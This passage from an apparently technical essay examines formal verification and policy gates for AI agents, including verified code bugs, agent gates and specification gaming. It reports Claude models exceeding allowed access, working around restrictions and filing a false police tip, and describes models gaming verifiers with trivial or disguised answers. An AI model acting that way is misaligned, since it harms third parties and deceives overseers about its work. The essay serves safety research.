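The test of lean-zip in April 2026 had a similar result. The tester, who described it on kirancodes.me, first removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that the AI testing agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs in parallel for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known weaknesses in similar software. It found four inputs that caused a crash.

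The memory error in the Lean runtime and the crash in the unverified part of lean-zip both began with the same number. A ZIP file contains a figure for the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything, passed this figure on without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A file of 156 bytes could therefore claim to hold several exabytes, and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash. If the figure was the largest that fits in 64 bits, the runtime failed in a different way. To work out how much memory to reserve, it added 24 to the figure:

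24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

The sum was too big for 64 bits, so it wrapped round to 23. The runtime then allocated about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. One check in the archive reader would have prevented an attacker from reaching either fault.

Finding no memory errors in the verified code after 105 million runs is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems, because the Lean language prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. The unverified archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. An older result that kirancodes.me mentions is better evidence. In 2011, researchers testing CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, found bugs in the unverified part that reads the programmer's code and none in the verified parts that optimise it.

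### A dispute over verified cryptography

All of this assumes that users know which parts of a program have proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) studies what happens when they don't, using two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper), libcrux and hpke-rs. It reports thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed.

Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One put the bytes of a number in the wrong order, which caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal protocol. In another, a message counter returned to zero after reaching its highest value, as in the Lean runtime, so the library could reuse a number that must be unique to each message. With some ciphers, this reuse would let an attacker recover the text.

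Cryspen replied in February 2026, after Kobeissi had published the first few findings. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, agreed that bugs collect in unverified code and gave figures from an older library, HACL*. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from a verified source, and the compiler added 1,800 lines of unverified helper code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the helper code, which makes up little more than 1% of the code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, and expressed great interest in any that verification should have caught.

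Kobeissi's company soon described three, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. They all concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One of its steps, decompression, turns a small number y into a larger one by computing 3329 × y ÷ 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Here d is the number of bits in y. Computers usually round by adding half of the divisor and then discarding the remainder. The correct formula and the one in Cryspen's specification were:

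correct: (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) ÷ 2^d, without the remainder

specification: (3329 × y + 1664) ÷ 2^d, without the remainder

Adding 1664, half of 3328, is correct in the reverse step, compression, which divides by 3329. Somebody had apparently used it for both steps. With d = 1 and y = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832.

The program used the correct formula, so it could not be proved to meet the specification, and trying to check such a proof would have exposed the mistake in the specification. Nobody had tried, because the build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it. The same settings also hid the fact that the specification of encryption left out a step that the program carried out correctly.

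The remaining fault was a false statement in a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit. The prover would have rejected it, but the build skipped slow proofs by default. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reruns its verification whenever the code changes, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on the slow proofs. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as fully verified.

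Kobeissi's paper adds a fourth fault in a specification, an incorrect description of multiplication in a signature scheme. Some other proofs took this description as an axiom. The paper counts all four faults as failures within the verified code, which is fair to the library's users, who had only the status page to rely on. But none of the three ML-KEM faults involved a false result whose proof a prover had checked. Kobeissi's company performs cryptographic audits and is openly quarrelling with Cryspen, which had blocked the company's GitHub account, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

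The fault with the slow proofs is a new kind of gap for the email company. Its proof might be sound and its assumptions true when someone first checks them, but a later change to the build settings might mean nobody checks the proof again. Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed considerably in how well they documented their proofs, ran them automatically and told users what the proofs covered.

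In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) then examined Hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust code into the prover's language. If Hax mistranslates the code, a proof about the translation may not apply to the code that people run. An agent's policy gate has the same weak point when a tool converts its verified code into another language, as Dafny did for PocketFlow.

An agent also interacts with far more outside systems than a cryptographic library does. HACL* converts input bytes to output bytes, and 1,800 lines of helper code connect it to the rest of the machine. A typical agent's tools connect it to databases, mail servers and websites that belong to other people, who change them without notice.

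### Models acting on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers were relying on a simulation without internet access, and the models had been told they were in one, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A proof that assumed no internet access could have validly concluded that the models' declared tools could affect only the simulation, but that conclusion would have been false.

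The failure was also hard to notice. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data access, and bypassed the limits of their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

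In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public. The model wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The website contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

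Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but acknowledged that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The false tip went through the interface, whereas the hidden email copy bypassed it. The model was allowed to fill in web pages, and it filled one in. The fault was in the rule, and a proof that the model had obeyed it might well have succeeded. It would be hard to write a better rule without banning forms altogether, because a form that searches for recipes can be technically similar to one that accuses somebody of murder, differing mainly in who reads the result.

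The incident does support one part of Moon and Varshney's argument. Anthropic's rules were instructions to the model, so they worked only if the model understood their purpose and followed them. A gate that refused every form would have blocked the tip whatever the model intended. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a good reason to enforce restrictions in software, but also to expect that a model will find the gaps in those restrictions, as Claude did with the limits on its web tool.

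In Philadelphia, the recipient's handling of tips limited the damage, and Anthropic did not control that handling. Something similar may have happened at the State Department. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed. A complete application or a more plausible tip might have gone further.

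Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Effect exclusivity is much easier to establish for a computer with no outside connection, but the earlier incidents showed that someone still has to check that the computer is disconnected. The email company cannot disconnect its agent, because the agent is useful only while it is connected to other people's systems.

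## Whether permitted actions add up to an acceptable result

The false murder tip reached the police through a form that the model was allowed to fill in, so nothing bypassed the interface. Even if nothing ever does, and a policy gate checks every call before it runs, calls that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An agent can also obey every rule and still fail to solve its user's problem.

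### A leak in three permitted steps

Sistla and colleagues give a short example of harm from a combination of calls. An agent with a command line may read a company's confidential inventory and may post status reports to GitHub. It runs three commands:

| Step | Command | What `report.txt` contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | A harmless status report |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv`, the inventory, over `report.txt` | The inventory |
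| 3 | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | The inventory |

Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands. A rule that checks only the command must either allow both, which leaks the inventory, or block both, which stops the status reports. A gate can distinguish them only if it uses information about what happened between them.

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, keeps track by giving every file a label. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a copy changes them as follows:

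label(destination) = the stricter of label(source) and label(destination's folder)

A second rule allows an upload to an outside site only if the file is Public. The report is Public at step 1, so Tether allows the upload. At step 2 the report takes on the inventory's label, Sensitive, so Tether blocks the upload at step 3. The label would carry over even if the agent passed the inventory through twenty temporary files.

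The agent has a label too, which rises when it reads a sensitive file and never falls. Under one of the sample policies, an agent that has read the inventory can no longer upload even a public file to an outside site. The rule is this strict because a model that has seen the inventory could include it in anything it writes.

The policies in boundary refinement proofs apply to single steps, but they can express the same rule if the recorded state includes the labels.

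### Rules about the history of calls

LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, keeps a journal of events and has three operators for rules about the past. ONCE is true if a matching event happened earlier. PREVIOUS checks the last relevant event. SINCE requires a condition to have held continuously since some earlier event. A shop could use them to require that a customer has confirmed an exchange and hasn't withdrawn the confirmation. A rule can be limited to one order's events, so that looking up one order doesn't permit a change to another.

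Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, LeanGuard's answer agrees with the formal meaning of the policy. The proof rules out a large class of bugs in the gate, but it doesn't show that the policy prevents any particular harm.

Sistla and colleagues proved that, under their main policy of 24 rules, seven properties hold after any sequence of allowed actions, however long. One is that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches a host outside the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, by induction on the sequence, and Lean checked them.

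These proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Another part of Tether determines which abstract actions a real command has performed, and nobody has proved that part correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it with generated commands and with an AI agent that they told to get past it. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which had gaps such as failing to track hard links (second names for the same file). None succeeded against the third version.

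He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that also checks what the agent intends to do. Each tool in Soteria has a *contract* made up of a *precondition* on its arguments and a *postcondition* on its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. Further rules govern how calls relate to each other. For example, an airline agent must check that no part of a trip has been flown before cancelling the reservation:

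for every Cancel(r) in the history, there is an earlier NoneFlown(r) that returned true

Before the agent acts, it writes a plan as a flowchart. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, which tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every rule. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. No path checks whether the customer has already flown, so the proof fails. The agent can then repair the plan before cancelling anything. A monitor also checks each call as the plan runs, because the agent may depart from the plan.

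Plans make it possible to enforce duties as well as prohibitions. One rule in He and colleagues' tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that can only refuse calls can't enforce this, since the agent could write the file and stop. Sistla and colleagues list such rules among those Tether can't enforce. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes reading the file back, and checks again at the end for duties left undone.

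Dafny has to assume that the tools' contracts are correct. Iyer and Babu (2026) similarly argue in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* that another defence, which hides dangerous tools from the agent, moves the need for trust to the contracts that its gate reads, so an attacker can attack those instead. Soteria stops if a tool's result breaks its postcondition, but only after the tool has run.

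### Compliance and usefulness

He and colleagues define precisely what their system should achieve. They write an agent's trace as the list of tools it called, with their arguments and results:

σ = (a₁, x₁, r₁), (a₂, x₂, r₂), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)

Here aᵢ is the i-th tool called, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ its result. The calls change the environment, which ends in the state Eₖ. He and colleagues judge a run by two conditions:

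- **Conformance:** σ satisfies every rule in the policy, and every call in σ meets its tool's precondition.
- **Utility:** U(Eₖ) is true, where U describes the outcome that the task calls for.

Conformance depends on the trace, whereas utility is a property of the final state. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and U requires its status to be "cancelled". An agent that cancels immediately leaves the database in the same state as one that first makes the required checks, but only the second agent's run conforms. If an agent looks up the reservation and then gives up, its run doesn't help the customer, but it still conforms because a run with no cancellation can't break a rule about cancellations.

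A run can meet both conditions and still turn out badly. If the customer misread the number and RES123 is a different holiday, the agent may follow the policy, leave the database as U requires, and cancel the wrong trip. Cancelling the trip the customer meant is a requirement in Jackson's sense, but U is only a formula about a database.

### How the gates performed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Of these, 164 came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, here of an airline and a shop. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files, documents and a terminal. Every run with Soteria conformed to the policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, with the best result from any of the four alternatives in brackets:

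| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

Task completion therefore ranged from 9% to 90% even with perfect compliance. The perfect compliance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor enforced the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence for the method, although Opus completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria (18.6%) than it did with no gate (30.2%), where it often broke rules.

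Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and with it they carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when it only refused calls. When it also returned the rule the call had violated and a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly below the original figure.

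In a second test, attackers tried to hijack the agents, either directly or through text that the agents read. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents no permission to change anything. The telecom tasks give a fairer comparison because they rarely need changes. Harmless telecom tasks succeeded about 75% of the time with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard was much less effective when the harm was in the agent's reply rather than in a tool call. Such attacks still worked in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

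Tether was tested on recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had a hidden harmful task. It blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 4.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When Sistla and colleagues gave that model Tether's policy to read, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs but missed more attacks.

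Tether's result might be worse in ordinary use, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks and counted only runs whose actions Tether could trace. They estimate that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other can't be judged without understanding the content. For instance, no rule about where data flows would catch an agent that sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit.

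### Forbidden calls that raise no error

A gate matters most when the tools don't enforce the rules themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies such tools in the airline domain of τ²-bench. The cancellation tool there checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid this. The agent may report success, and the log shows no sign of a problem. In 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

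Reddy and colleagues added four short programs, or gates, that compare a proposed change with the airline's rules and its database. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate for cancellations, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 5% of another gate's refusals were correct. GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. In the shop, where the tools enforce their own rules, gates made little difference.

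Putting the rules in software helps, but someone first has to extract them from a policy document. *NOMOS* measures how often this goes wrong when a language model does it. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 (36.7%) had structural defects, as did 7 of the 53 (13.2%) for the shop. One defective rule came from the instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no customer could have got past that step.

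Simple checks against the tool schemas catch defects like this, but they miss a rule that runs without errors and means the opposite of what the policy intended. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. When the developers replayed old conversations, this rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had done its job. The checks also miss conflicts between rules that work separately, such as two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

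After repairs, the gate reduced the share of database changes that broke the rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agents still made 113 changes that obeyed the rules, down from 119, so the share didn't fall because they had stopped acting.

In a separate banking test, a correct rule still allowed some payments prompted by attackers. The gate refused every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to the attacker's instruction by paying someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed payments to such people.

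### The "verifier tax"

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead it to a safe alternative. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that in one study a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a mistake or a violation. The survey attributes this to blocked agents looking for other unsafe ways to reach their goals. It calls the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely the *verifier tax*, and its summary of the evidence makes the stronger claim that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success.

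The study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, and it doesn't show such a reduction. They ran two small open models through 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In some episodes the model acted alone. In others a verifier reviewed each action before it ran, with or without the written policy to hand. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so these results concern one model's judgement of its own work and not a formal gate. The percentages of tasks completed were:

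| Model and setting | Completed safely, acting alone | Completed safely, verifier with policy | Completed at all, acting alone | Completed at all, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Safe success was close to zero before anyone added a verifier, and if anything it rose slightly afterward. The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Almost every task the model completed there under the verifier still involved a violation, so the verifier missed many violations.

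Most of the violations in the shop were made-up identifiers. In one episode, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. Dantas and colleagues explain such inventions as attempts to get round a block, but in this episode the agent chose the unsafe action first, with no verifier to block it.

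Sah and colleagues also use "verifier tax" to mean the extra computation that checking requires. The verified agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the language model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes and accounts for almost none of the poor results.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of their claim as "Very Low" and note that nobody has replicated the figures. Their systematic search ended in May, before the tests of Soteria, LeanGuard and Tether came out.

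These later tests support a more modest version of the claim, that agents are bad at recovering from a refusal. With LeanGuard's hints, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Some of the refused actions should never have happened, so the ideal rate is below 100%, but 9.1% is still low. Recovery seems to depend a lot on what other support the agent has. When He and colleagues added the monitor to agents that already had a checked plan, compliant success on airline tasks rose from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

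### Starting from the harm

All these gates start from rules that somebody has already thought of. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the harm instead. The paper adapts *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, which safety engineers use on aircraft and self-driving vehicles to look for accidents that arise when parts interact, even if every part is working as designed.

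Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague to explain why. Each call is of a kind the agent is meant to make.

The analysis works back from people to tools:

1. List the people the agent could affect. Here they are the user and the others invited to meetings.
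2. Ask what each of them values, and turn it into a loss. The user could lose privacy, and a colleague could miss a change of time.
3. Find behaviour that would cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and state requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must tell everyone invited about a change promptly.
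5. Turn the requirements into rules about tools. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to the recipient, and each `update_event` call must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

Software outside the agent would then enforce the rules by blocking some data flows, requiring others, allowing safe ones without asking, and referring doubtful ones to the user. Doshi and colleagues hope this would spare users from approving every call, since people who see too many requests stop reading them.

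Doshi and colleagues checked a small model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it while following the rules. This result is weaker than the proofs about Tether's policy, which cover runs of any length, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

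The method would probably have caught the calendar leak, because privacy is an obvious thing for a user to value, but it still depends on somebody thinking of each loss. Turning requirements into rules also leaves out part of what was required, as it does for Jackson's lift. If the requirement is that colleagues learn of the change and the rule is that the agent sends an email, the agent can satisfy the rule with a message that bounces.

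Rules derived in this way can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the other rule requires an email after every change, so under both rules it could never move a meeting.

The privacy rule also needs a reliable label on every piece of data. Doshi and colleagues would make such labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, where the existing annotations are optional hints. They think a company could trust the labels on its own tools but would need certification or trusted suppliers for anyone else's. That seems wise, since Shi and colleagues found that the description didn't match the code in about one tool in nine.

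Doshi and colleagues recommend the method only for agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to say what safety requires of an agent that might do anything. The first step is to list the people the agent could affect. For a calendar agent, those are the user and the people in the user's meetings. Even this step would be hard to finish for an assistant with a web browser and a bank card.

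## Whether a specification holds when a system optimises against it

A specification that works for an ordinary program may fail when a capable system searches for the easiest way to satisfy it. In *specification gaming*, the system satisfies the specification as written but misses its purpose. A valid proof doesn't rule this out, and if developers reward a model whenever a verifier accepts its work, they may train it to exploit mistakes in their specifications.

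### Specifying a sort

Suppose that someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification:

for every input list, the output list is in ascending order

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is very short and perfectly valid. The author could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then the program can return a list of zeros. Requiring the two lists to contain the same numbers doesn't quite work either, because the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose one of the threes. The usual solution is to require the output to be a permutation of the input:

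for every input list, the output list is in ascending order, and each number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input

Only one output is now possible for each input, so any program that meets the specification sorts correctly. (It might still take a thousand years.)

Sorting is easy to specify because two short conditions cover everything that matters about the output. Nobody has similar conditions for an email that doesn't mislead its reader. Specifications can also be wrong when nothing is exploiting them. The rule for Moon and Varshney's document agent applied to no documents, and Cryspen's library had the wrong rounding formula. Optimisation makes such mistakes more dangerous because a search keeps any output that satisfies the specification, even if the output is wrong.

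### When a proxy is hackable

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, a *reward function* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when optimising a proxy could make things worse.

Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) what it earns under the true reward. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

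J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement and is actually a loss.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values it less, so the proxy and the owner's values are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no two of the eight possible cleaning plans have opposite orders under the proxy and the owner's values.

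That proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward function. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's function. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the owner is better off with the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It also covers any smaller set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities.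 The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Both J₁ and J₂ are therefore linear in the same frequencies. Two linear functions that slope in different directions always leave some small step that goes up on one and down on the other.

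Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function there is another, non-constant one that is unhackable with it and ranks the policies in such a set differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, which the original proof used without stating, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line.

The definition depends only on whether a harmful switch between policies exists, even though training might never produce that switch. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict. It applies the definition to only two policies, a trained one and a reference, and shows that a pair of reward functions is unhackable on that set.

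A formal specification can act as a proxy too, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for any other. Take the rule that the output must be in ascending order, and compare two models that write sorting programs:

| What the model writes | Programs that pass | Programs that sort |
|---|---|---|
| Always the program that returns an empty list | 100% | 0% |
| A correct program 60% of the time, and otherwise one that leaves lists out of order | 60% | 60% |

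Training on the specification would favour the first model. Comparing single programs shows no reversal, because the empty-list program and the correct one both pass. The specification is unhackable on this finite set, but it does not favour the program that works.

### Whether a system can stop optimising

Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a system that must keep the chance of harm below one in 10,000 can stop optimising once it reaches that target.

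This answers part of the theorem, because a reversal requires one policy to score lower than another on the proxy and so cannot occur among policies that all score perfectly. But the program that always returns an empty list also scores perfectly. A system that stops at the first program to satisfy the rule about ascending order will probably choose this one, since it is easier to write and to prove than a real sort.

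Full satisfaction is enough only if everything that satisfies the specification is acceptable. Let V be the set of programs that satisfy the specification and C the set that people would accept. The requirement is

V ⊆ C

A specification can meet this condition and be far too strict. The email company, for example, could restrict its agent to five fixed messages, none of which mentions bank details. That would rule out many useful emails, but no amount of optimisation would produce a false email about a supplier's account. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Showing that V lies inside C is the hard part, because nobody has a definition of C.

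The agent's task usually puts further pressure on the specification. If a client needs figures by noon and a rule forbids emailing the figures, the agent gains nothing by obeying the rule more thoroughly, but it still gains by delivering them. It therefore has a reason to look for a route the rule permits, such as putting the figures in the web addresses it requests. A limited task with a clear end point would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

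Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it, so a specification for a system that plans well may have to be highly accurate. They hope AI will help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree, which people could then settle.

### Rewarding a model for verified programs

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, used Dafny's verification result as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each task consisted of an English description, a formal contract and an empty method for the model to fill in. The thesis used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation.

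For each training task, the model wrote eight programs. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny couldn't verify it, and 0 otherwise. A program also scored 0 if it changed the contract or contained a command that switches off verification, which blocked the crudest ways of cheating.

The average validation score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then examined the programs that the model had written for five of the validation tasks. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had the contract

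ensures result >= 0

and the model's program simply returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract contained a helper function that worked out the answer, and the model's program called that function.

The cowbell program is useless for packing cowbells. The farm program is correct and would satisfy a user. It failed only as a training exercise, because the model got full marks without working out how to calculate the area. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise to 0.581 came from gaming.

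Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and how much of the solution each task gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks, and a new training run on them peaked at 0.247 on the held-out tasks and ended at 0.097. Weak contracts had probably inflated the original score, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the drop doesn't measure gaming alone.

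A later run gave a model with about 30 billion parameters four attempts per task and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. After training, the model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks, up from 5.4%. The thesis compares the 31.1% with the earlier 9.7%, but the model, the scoring and the number of attempts had all changed. The error messages seem to have helped little with repairs, since 87 of the 90 successful runs in the validation logs passed on the first attempt.

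Tan concludes that using a verifier moves the problem of designing a reward into the contracts. The automatic checks caught altered contracts and disabled proofs, but couldn't reliably detect contracts that were too weak to begin with.

Larger models have gamed a different kind of checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. The model had to write a logical rule to tell them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program then checked whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle. Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list as a rule about particular cars, so that it looked like a proper answer.

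Helff and colleagues detected this shortcut by renaming all the trains and cars and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards, never took it.

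They also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the model increasingly gave answers that passed but failed after renaming. With renaming built into the checker, the gap between pass rates before and after renaming stayed near zero. This is good evidence that closing a loophole removes the incentive to use it, at least in one family of puzzles. But somebody had to know what the loophole was, and this checker tested answers on examples instead of proving anything about all inputs.

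### Penalising weak specifications

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, train models on the opposite task, in which the program is finished and the model writes the specification. Here the verifier alone is a very poor reward, because the model can write

ensures true

which every program satisfies.

Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. Verification establishes P ⊆ S, which Huang and colleagues call soundness. A specification is *complete* if S ⊆ P, meaning that it allows only pairs the program can produce. The specification `ensures true` is sound but allows every output.

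SpecRL estimates completeness by testing. A language model proposes inputs, SpecRL runs the program to get the real outputs, and the language model replaces these with plausible wrong ones. A good specification should reject the altered input-output pairs. Among specifications that verify, SpecRL gives a higher reward to those that reject more of these pairs.

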